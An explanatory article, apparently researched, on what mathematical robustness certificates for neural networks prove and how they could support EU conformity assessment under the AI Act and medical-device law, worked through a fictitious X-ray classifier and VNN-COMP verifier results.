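# What mathematical robustness certificates can and cannot support in regulatory certification

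## Two meanings of "certificate"

In machine-learning research, a robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same for every change to its input within a set limit. In product regulation, a certificate is a document in which an official or accredited body declares that a product or system meets legal requirements for its intended use. A company that sells a neural network inside a medical device may want to use robustness certificates as evidence for a regulatory certificate, and the body that issues it must then decide how much weight to give them.

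Researchers developed robustness certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network change its answer, such as an image with changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker can find these changes with much the same gradient methods that engineers use to train the network. Most defences stop one particular attack but fail against the next. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes certified defences as the alternative, because they guarantee that no input change within a whole family will alter the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one. The paper also warns that the word "certification" leads people to expect an absolute gain in security, which the mathematics does not provide.

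In a fictitious example, a supplier sells a classifier that reads X-ray images and outputs "fracture" or "no fracture". Each image has 224 by 224 pixels and 3 channels, so the network receives 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. In its file, the supplier reports "70% certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0" as proof of robustness. Understanding this claim requires most of the field's vocabulary.

### What the supplier's number means

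The property behind the number is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives every input x' within ε of x the same class as x. In symbols, as Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes it:

$$\forall x'.\ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \Longrightarrow \mathrm{ArgMax}(N(x')) = \mathrm{ArgMax}(N(x))$$

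N(x) is the list of scores that the network computes, one for each class, and ArgMax picks the class with the highest score. The formula covers every x' in the ball around x, far more inputs than anyone could test one by one, but none outside it. Robustness around every possible input is called global robustness. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), existing tools for checking global robustness cannot handle networks as large as tools for local robustness can.

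Local robustness is one example of a specification, the formal statement of what someone wants to prove. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a condition on the inputs paired with a condition on the outputs. For one of the supplier's X-rays, the input condition might be "within l2 distance 1.0 of this image" and the output condition "the class is fracture". Changing either condition produces a different specification, even if plain English would call both robustness. An international standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives the example of whether a network that labels a photograph "car" changes that label when someone modifies the value of one arbitrary pixel.

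Whether the supplier's certificates answer that pixel question depends on the norm, which is the way of measuring the size of a change. The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, and the l0 norm is the number of elements that changed. If a faulty detector element turns one black pixel white, three of the 150,528 numbers move from 0 to 1, so the change has l0 size 3, l-infinity size 1 and l2 size √3, about 1.73. If instead the whole image gets brighter by one step on a 256-level grey scale, the l-infinity size is only about 0.004, but the l2 size is about 1.52. Both changes lie outside an l2 radius of 1.0, so the supplier's certificates do not establish that the network is stable under them, although it may well be.

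The certified radius is the size of the largest change to a given input for which a certificate holds. It is a proven lower bound on the distance from that input to the nearest one that the network puts in another class. The radius varies between inputs, so one X-ray might have a certified radius of 0.4 and another 2.1. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 around an input might contain every other sample in a dataset or none of them.

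Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the stated radius. If the supplier used 1,000 test X-rays, 700 met both conditions. The network got some of the other 300 wrong, and it got the rest right but the supplier has no certificate for them at radius 1.0.

The 70% is the share of test images that have a certificate, and it carries over to other X-rays only as far as they resemble the test images. Each of the 700 certificates is a mathematical statement about one image, so the next patient's X-ray has no certificate until someone computes one for it. Designers commonly estimate a network's overall robustness from such percentages, which helps them compare networks, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* states that the estimate gives no guarantee around unseen inputs.

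The meaning of the missing 30% depends on the verifier. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as returning one of three answers: it has proved local robustness, it has found a nearby input with a different class (a counterexample), or the check was inconclusive. A sound verifier never declares a false property true, given its assumptions. A complete verifier proves every true property, given enough time. If the nearest class change for an X-ray lies at distance 0.9, a sound verifier will never return "proved" at radius 1.0. If the nearest class change lies at 1.3, the property at radius 1.0 is true and a complete verifier will eventually prove it, but a sound and incomplete one may prove robustness only up to 0.8 and return "inconclusive" at 1.0. Some of the supplier's uncertified images may therefore be robust at the required radius.

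Completeness is hard to achieve because the local robustness problem is NP-hard, so in practice the worst cases become intractable as networks grow. Many tools therefore compute only cautious bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how other tools reach completeness by using such bounds in a branch-and-bound search, which splits a hard problem into smaller ones until it can settle each.

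Soundness depends on a proof's assumptions. Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. Murray and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) both examine this difference. Randomized smoothing methods certify a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Their certificates hold with high probability, so they are not proofs in the strict sense.

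Every specification depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker or a disturbance can change. The supplier's implicit threat model covers changes to pixel values made after the scanner has produced the image, with a total l2 size of at most 1.0. A rotated or shifted image is unlikely to fall within that limit. The threat model does not cover an attacker who tampers with the training data to plant a hidden trigger, or one who copies the model.

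The formula also doesn't use the true label. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and that even an image already altered by an attacker can have one. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same class, which has a certificate at every input but is useless. An X-ray classifier that always answered "no fracture", for example, would be perfectly robust. Certified accuracy fixes this on the test set, where the supplier knows the true labels, but in a hospital nobody knows the true label when the classifier runs.

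### What a regulatory certificate covers

A regulatory certificate comes at the end of a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. The X-ray classifier, for example, would fall under European medical-device law. As the European Commission (2012) explained in proposing the current rules, medium- and high-risk devices go through a conformity assessment that involves an independent third party, called a notified body, which a member state designates and monitors. No public authority approves a device before sale. A device that passes the assessment bears the CE marking and can circulate freely in the EU.

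The assessment concerns the device and what its maker intends it for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into four risk classes by their intended purpose and inherent risks. Two suppliers could sell the same network, one for organizing an archive and the other for helping emergency room doctors decide whom to treat. They would face quite different legal questions, even though a mathematical robustness certificate for the network does not depend on its intended purpose.

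The classifier will also come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the resulting framework for medical devices as dual, although the Commission is to gain the power to waive AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. The AI Act's high-risk duties for such products apply from 2 August 2028, under an amendment the EU adopted in 2026.

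A regulatory certificate expires. Medical-device certificates run for five years, after which the manufacturer must submit a new dossier even if the product has barely changed. According to COCIR (2025), a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, that review concentrates on changes since the last certification and on experience from the market. Under the AI Act, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and four years for the uses listed in Annex III, and it can be extended after re-assessment (European Commission, *Article 44*). If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time.

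Trevino reports in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that a Commission proposal of December 2025 would abolish the five-year cycle for devices. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

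A hospital that buys a certified device relies on a competent body's judgement that the evidence shows the device meets the requirements for its stated purpose. This judgement is much broader than a theorem about one image, but it is less conclusive and can rest partly on legal presumption. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A system that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption is not yet available for robustness. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with an October 2026 update, reports one harmonised standard under the Act so far, on quality management.

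The judgement can also be wrong, or can stop applying to what the manufacturer ships. European device regulation drew harsh criticism after French authorities investigated Poly Implant Prothèse, a breast implant manufacturer. For years the company had filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material in its approved design, so the certificate did not describe the implants patients received.

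| | Robustness certificate | Regulatory certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One trained model with fixed weights | The whole product or system |
| Inputs covered | Every input within the radius of one given input | Whatever the intended use brings |
| Property | The class does not change | The system meets the legal requirements |
| Duration | No expiry date, but a changed model needs a new one | Four or five years at most under current EU rules, renewable and revocable |
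| Issuer | Whoever runs the tool, often the supplier | A notified body |
| Consequence if wrong | A nearby input changes the class, perhaps unnoticed | Possible harm to users; restriction, suspension or withdrawal |

### From the supplier's number to a legal claim

The supplier wants the assessor to infer from "70% certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0" that "this system meets the legal requirement of robustness". That inference depends on at least six further claims.

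1. Right property: the legal requirement is, at least in part, a requirement that the class stay the same under small changes to pixel values.
2. Valid computation: the tool was sound, its assumptions held, and the supplier ran it correctly on a suitable test set.
3. Same system as deployed: the model in the proof and the model in the hospital have the same weights, the same image preparation and the same arithmetic, or the differences demonstrably do not matter.
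4. Relevant input changes: an l2 ball of radius 1.0 contains the disturbances and attacks to expect in the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the supplier intends the system to work.
5. Correct outputs: the stable answer is also the right one, for the patients whom the hospital will actually see.
6. Rest of the system: the scanner, the software around the model, the display, the radiologist and later updates do not undo what the model gets right.

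The claims are largely independent, so a strong result on one does not make up for a gap in another. Even a flawless proof is worth very little if it is about the wrong model or covers only changes that never occur. An assurance case is safety engineers' term for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The supplier's file contains one piece of evidence but not yet the argument. That evidence bears mainly on the second claim and, for the test images only, on the fifth.

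## What the law asks a provider to show

The supplier's X-ray classifier will have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, is responsible for meeting the requirements. Article 15 does not specify a radius, a norm or a failure rate.

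### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The article does not define "appropriate", but Article 8 gives a little guidance by requiring providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A classifier that sorts an archive can therefore meet the duty at a lower level than one that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first. The required level can also rise over time. If robustness certificates became routine in medical imaging, an assessor could reasonably ask why a file had none.

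Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, and it gives providers no instructions. The legislators therefore knew that nobody had settled how to measure these properties.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect them. If the supplier relies on its 70% figure, the hospital's instructions should include some version of it.

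Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Read literally, this is stricter than "appropriate", but the provider can meet it without a stable model because the paragraph allows backups and fail-safe plans. For example, if a detector element failed and turned a pixel white, software that detected the failure and withheld the answer would deal with the fault even if the network were quite fragile. The paragraph also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs, and a certificate for a fixed model can't show that they have done so.

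Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which the law firm Lewis Silkin reads as an element of proportionality. Of these threats, a robustness certificate addresses only adversarial examples, and it covers only prevention, while the paragraph also mentions detecting, responding to and resolving attacks.

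Machine-learning researchers treat adversarial examples as the central problem of robustness, but the Act puts them under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mostly for faults and accidents. The supplier's certificate is relevant to both paragraphs because it holds for any change inside the ball, whether a failing sensor or an attacker caused it. The supplier still has to argue each case separately, because an l2 ball may model electronic noise reasonably well and an attacker's changes poorly, or the reverse.

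Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, comes closest to setting a number. It requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose, and providers must choose these themselves before testing. The supplier's file reports 70% at radius 1.0 but does not include the supplier's target or the reason for it. An assessor could object to that omission without disputing the mathematics.

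### Who checks the claim

Article 43 determines whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence before sale.

| System | Conformity assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, biometrics, without such standards | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
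| Annex III, all other uses | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI Act's requirements | 2 August 2028 |

Internal control means the provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. A company that sells software for sorting job applications could put a robustness certificate in that documentation, and perhaps no outsider would read it until an authority asked for it.

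A notified body examines the X-ray supplier's file under both device law and the AI Act. The Act lets the body demand further evidence, run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it and, once other means have failed, obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. A robustness certificate suits this scrutiny well, because anyone with the weights, the test images and the tool can recompute it.

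This scheme no longer covers some products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how a 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where sector law governs the AI instead. Aviation, which has its own approach to formal proofs, is also in Section B.

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. Several of its items bear directly on a robustness certificate:

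- the validation and testing procedures, the test data and its main characteristics, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness
- test logs and test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible
- the cybersecurity measures
- an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system
- the harmonised standards applied or, where the provider applied none, a detailed description of how the system meets the requirements, including any other standards used

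Under the fourth item, the provider would have to justify "l2 radius 1.0" by explaining why Euclidean distance is a sensible measure for X-rays from this scanner and why 1.0 is large enough to matter. The rest of the file includes a general description of the system, its design choices and limitations, human oversight, risk management and the plan for monitoring after sale. The provider keeps the whole file available to the authorities for ten years.

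A provider that fails to meet Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* notes. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. Misleading the authorities carries a separate, smaller fine. Fraunhofer FOKUS lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds and the thoroughness of robustness testing among the points that must be assessed in context rather than answered yes or no. A company can therefore be fined for missing a level that no legal text states, so it has good reason to document how it chose its own.

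### Dates and standards in December 2026

The dates in the table come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was signed on 8 July 2026 and is in force (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Act had set August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarified who benefits from this grace period. If the X-ray supplier's classifier is on sale before August 2028, it could remain exempt from Article 15 for years, but device law would still apply to it.

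Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The package included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

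One harmonised standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It specifies a quality management system for AI providers, meaning the procedures by which a company organizes its design, testing and record-keeping. The draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption that its quality system meets the Act. The presumption does not extend to the network, which can be fragile even if the company is well run and documents it thoroughly.

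The most relevant standard is behind schedule. In February 2026, accuracy and robustness shared a single draft, prEN 18229-2, which ETUC described as about to go to the Commission before public enquiry. By July, that number belonged to a draft on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts of the series, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy or robustness. The two topics then became separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of Part 5, on robustness, and DIN gives the same date for Part 4, on accuracy. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows that the Commission's request also treats the two as separate items.

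Part 5 still has to be approved and cited. EN 18286 was cited about nine months after its public enquiry ended. At a similar pace, a robustness standard could well exist by August 2028, when the X-ray supplier's duties begin, but that looks much less certain for December 2027.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, may matter more for adversarial examples. It adopts the list of attacks in paragraph 5. According to DIN, it aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organizational solution adequately achieves a given goal. The draft came out in mid-2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If any European standard soon defines a role for certificates against adversarial examples, it will probably be this one.

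Few outsiders can follow this work because the committees treat their drafts as confidential. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Article 15 applies to a high-risk system built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, but not to the model itself. The European Parliament notes that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

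### What the ISO standards add

Providers can already use international standards for testing neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (ISO, 2023), is the closest match to a robustness certificate. The engineer builds a formal model that captures every possible behaviour of the network, states the requirement mathematically, and then runs a verifier to check whether the network meets it.

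The requirement can concern stability, sensitivity, relevance or reachability. Stability means that the output does not change under a given disturbance, and the supplier's certificates prove this for each image. Sensitivity requirements limit how much the output may change. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output, and reachability concerns whether a system that acts in an environment can end up in certain states, such as a collision. According to the standard's introduction, formal methods can have trouble with large networks.

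Part 3 of the series covers statistical methods. ISO (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025, and the ballot on it closed on 27 April 2026. Under the draft, an organization must describe the intended domain of use and list the disturbances it expects there. It then sets a threshold before the assessment, justifies it, and tests the disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations. For a targeted test, the network counts as robust if its failure rate is below the threshold. ISO supplies no figure for the threshold, which the organization derives from the task, the context and good practice.

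According to the draft, statistical approaches "are not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee, but they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. To measure adversarial robustness, for instance, a tester sets a maximum change to the input and runs known attacks, such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. A low error rate means only that those attacks mostly failed, whereas a proof covers every attack within the limit. The supplier needs both kinds of evidence, because a statistical test can easily include rotated images, poor exposure or a different patient population, for which a useful formal specification may be hard to write.

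Neither part fully covers randomized smoothing. It uses sampling, like the methods in Part 3, but a theorem turns the samples into a statement about every input in the ball. A provider that cites these standards for a smoothing certificate should explain which parts it followed and where it departed from them.

Neither part of ISO/IEC 24029 gives a presumption of conformity, because neither is a European standard that the Commission requested and then cited in the Official Journal. The European AI committee collaborated with ISO on Part 2, which makes adoption easier, but Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* shows the European adoption project at a preliminary stage and has no entries after January 2023. Adoption alone would not give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, went out for European adoption in early 2026, and ETUC stressed that nobody intends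 to harmonise it under the AI Act.

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the Act, argues that the law does not adequately specify what robustness means or how to assess it, so providers have little idea how to demonstrate compliance. According to the paper, a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which disturbances. Because the answers depend on the use, the data and the model, the paper proposes general standards for shared principles and terms, more specific standards for each domain that identify the risks and suitable tests, and a repository to which providers can add new methods.

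The practical complaint is strong because a provider that picks its own threshold has an incentive to pick one that its network already passes. Two notified bodies can also reach opposite conclusions from the same 70% figure without misreading the Act.

But putting a certified radius in Article 15 itself would have been worse. Brightening by one grey step has an l2 size of 1.52 on the supplier's images but 4.0 on a single-channel image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A statutory radius of 2.0 would cover this disturbance on the supplier's images but not on the larger ones, and it would be meaningless for software that reads job applications. A fixed norm would also encourage companies to optimize for it and neglect disturbances it measures badly. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act each time the figure went out of date.

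The paper's proposal is compatible with an open-ended statute because it puts the detail in standards, which seems the right place for it. As of late 2026, however, the robustness standard does not yet exist, and the planned one is general by design, so it may still let the provider choose the radius and the norm. Proposals to write a maximum failure rate into law are meant to avoid this problem by limiting the outcome instead of the disturbance.

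### How a formal result can carry legal weight

No provision of the AI Act gives a robustness certificate automatic legal effect. A certificate can be given weight in four ways, which differ in who must accept it and for what purpose.

A provider can already include a robustness certificate as evidence in the technical file. The certificate goes into the test reports, the choice of norm and radius into the explanation of the metrics, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 into the list of other standards used. Nobody is obliged to presume conformity from it. Its weight depends on how well the provider relates the guarantee that the class does not change within a given ball to the faults and attacks identified in the risk analysis. A notified body may well find a small radius with a good explanation more persuasive than a large radius with none.

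If a future harmonised standard, such as EN 18229-5 or EN 18282, named formal verification as a way to meet one of its requirements, a provider that followed the standard would benefit from the presumption of conformity. To get it, the provider would have to produce a proof and also meet the standard's conditions on tools, test data and thresholds. If the standards are never published, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which have a similar effect.

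A certificate can serve as a **contractual warranty**. If the X-ray supplier buys its network from another developer, the developer could promise a certified accuracy of at least 70% at l2 radius 1.0, for specified weights, on an agreed test set and with a named tool. This promise would be easier to check than most claims about AI, and a shortfall would entitle the X-ray supplier to whatever remedy the contract provides. Article 25 of the Act already obliges most component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. But a warranty binds only its parties. The notified body need not defer to it, and the X-ray supplier remains responsible for the whole device.

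**As evidence in a liability case.** The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

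A certificate could help either side in a dispute. Suppose a classifier missed a patient's fracture, and the patient's lawyer blames electronic noise in the detector. The supplier computes a certificate for the image the network received and finds an l2 radius of 1.0, while engineers agree that the noise had an l2 size of at most 0.6. The noise-free image then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have answered "no fracture" without the noise too. This rules out the noise as the cause, but it also proves that the network was wrong about a clean X-ray, which may help the patient's case more than the noise argument would have.

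The 300 test images that did not count towards the 70% could also come up in court. In most member states, manufacturers can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. A supplier whose own verifier had found counterexamples close to ordinary X-rays would struggle to make that defence. An inconclusive result is less damaging, but a court might still ask what the supplier did about it. The directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person.

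## Computing a certificate: verifiers, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

The X-ray supplier could have obtained "70% certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0" using bound propagation, a Lipschitz bound or randomized smoothing, and the figure alone doesn't show which. An assessor has to know, because the methods prove different things. A guarantee from randomized smoothing, for example, holds only if the hospital runs the supplier's trained network in a particular way.

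### Bound propagation and complete verification

Bound propagation pushes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network, layer by layer, and works out how far the winning class's lead could shrink. A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs and two hidden units. Each unit applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad \text{margin} = h_2 - 2h_1 - 0.2$$

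The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other class, so the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive. At x = (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2, h2 is 1.0 and the margin is 0.4.

Now let each input change by up to ε, which gives an l-infinity ball. Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in turn:

1. x1 lies between 0.6 − ε and 0.6 + ε, and x2 lies between 0.4 − ε and 0.4 + ε.
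2. x1 − x2 is at most 0.2 + 2ε, so h1 is at most 0.2 + 2ε.
3. x1 + x2 is at least 1 − 2ε, so h2 is at least 1 − 2ε.
4. The margin is therefore at least (1 − 2ε) − 2(0.2 + 2ε) − 0.2, which equals 0.4 − 6ε.

This bound is positive for every ε below about 0.067, so the method certifies the input up to that size.

The true limit is 0.1. For any ε up to 0.1, x1 − x2 cannot become negative, so neither ReLU changes its input and the margin is −x1 + 3x2 − 0.2. Its lowest value in the ball is 0.4 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.1, at the input (0.7, 0.3). Interval bounds give a smaller limit because the fourth step combines the lowest possible h2 with the highest possible h1. No single input produces both, because h2 is lowest when x1 is at the bottom of its range and h1 is highest when x1 is at the top.

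Interval bounds are sound, because the real margin never falls below the computed bound, but they are not complete. At ε = 0.08 they return "inconclusive" because the bound is −0.08, although the real margin never drops below +0.08. They also return "inconclusive" at ε = 0.12, where the property is false because the input (0.72, 0.28) has a margin of −0.08.

Linear bound propagation gives a tighter bound. It carries formulas in x1 and x2 through the network instead of pairs of numbers, so it accounts for h1 and h2 depending on the same inputs. In the example it finds the exact limit. In a realistic network, some ReLUs are on in one part of the ball and off in another. The tool has to enclose each of these between straight lines, which makes the bound loose again.

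A complete verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each one, a method called branch and bound. At ε = 0.075, interval bounds show only that the margin is at least −0.05, so they neither prove nor disprove the property. If the verifier cuts the ball in two at x1 = 0.6, the margin is at least 0.10 in the lower half and at least 0.025 in the upper half. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds in the whole ball. Using two halves raises the certified limit from 0.067 to 0.08, and using four slices raises it to 0.089. On large networks, tools usually split on whether an undecided ReLU is on or off, and they search for counterexamples at the same time.

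Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers approach the same question by using logic to search the ball for an input at which the margin is not positive. The solver sets each ReLU to on or off and checks whether any such input is consistent with that combination. If none is, it records the conflict so as not to try the same combination again. Once it has ruled out every combination, it has proved that the margin is positive throughout the ball. With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, so both approaches may run out of time.

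### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182 and gave one wrong answer. The other 208 problems ended in a timeout, an error or an inconclusive result. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

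| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
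| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG-16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved. This is partly because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, each of which needs its own approximation. Difficulty also depends on how much the input may change. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to a single pixel, and others to every pixel.

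VGG-16 takes 150,528 numbers as input, as does the supplier's X-ray classifier, so complete verification of the classifier may be possible. But 18 problems are few compared with the 1,000 the supplier would need.

The overall success rate of 94% also depends on which problems were included. Almost a third are safeNLP problems, which use tiny networks, and without them the rate is 91%. Tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. However, the builders of several image benchmarks removed problems that a simple method could already prove, so the rates in the table understate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images.

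The benchmarks also cover properties other than "the class does not change". Some check that a component's predicted remaining life falls when the wear readings rise, or that a power-grid model respects physical limits. Another attaches an image generator to a digit classifier, so the verifier covers sheared digits instead of an ordinary norm ball. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems in that benchmark.

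Timeouts still limit verification, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One of the 2026 benchmarks came from an experiment with 60,000 robustness problems on six such networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and 14% for one wide network.

### When a verifier gets it wrong

The winner's record in 2026 is not typical. NeuralSAT, an SMT-style tool that finished fourth, solved 2,637 problems and gave 94 wrong answers. The tool nnenum gave 58 wrong answers, and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, finished second. It solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers.

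A year earlier, the number of wrong answers depended on how strictly the organizers checked counterexamples. Because of rounding, the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the organizers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems and had no wrong answers with or without this tolerance. In 2026 the organizers stopped counting a near miss against a tool that had returned "proved".

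SobolBox makes errors because it samples the network's outputs, searches for extremes and returns "proved" if those it finds don't violate the property. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV is a conventional verifier except for an optional mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. A compliance file containing "verified with NNV" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the mode.

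False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a "proved" result usually comes with nothing to check. In the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's builders had removed the problems on which their attack succeeded, which left almost nothing that could expose a false proof. ACT may be right about all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and an assessor would be unwise to rely on the extra 77. The organizers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

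Until then, the supplier can, with little extra work, run a second, independently written verifier on the same images and include problems with known answers. One VNN-COMP benchmark has such problems, with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. It exposed eight of NeuralSAT's errors and the winner's only error.

### Lipschitz certification

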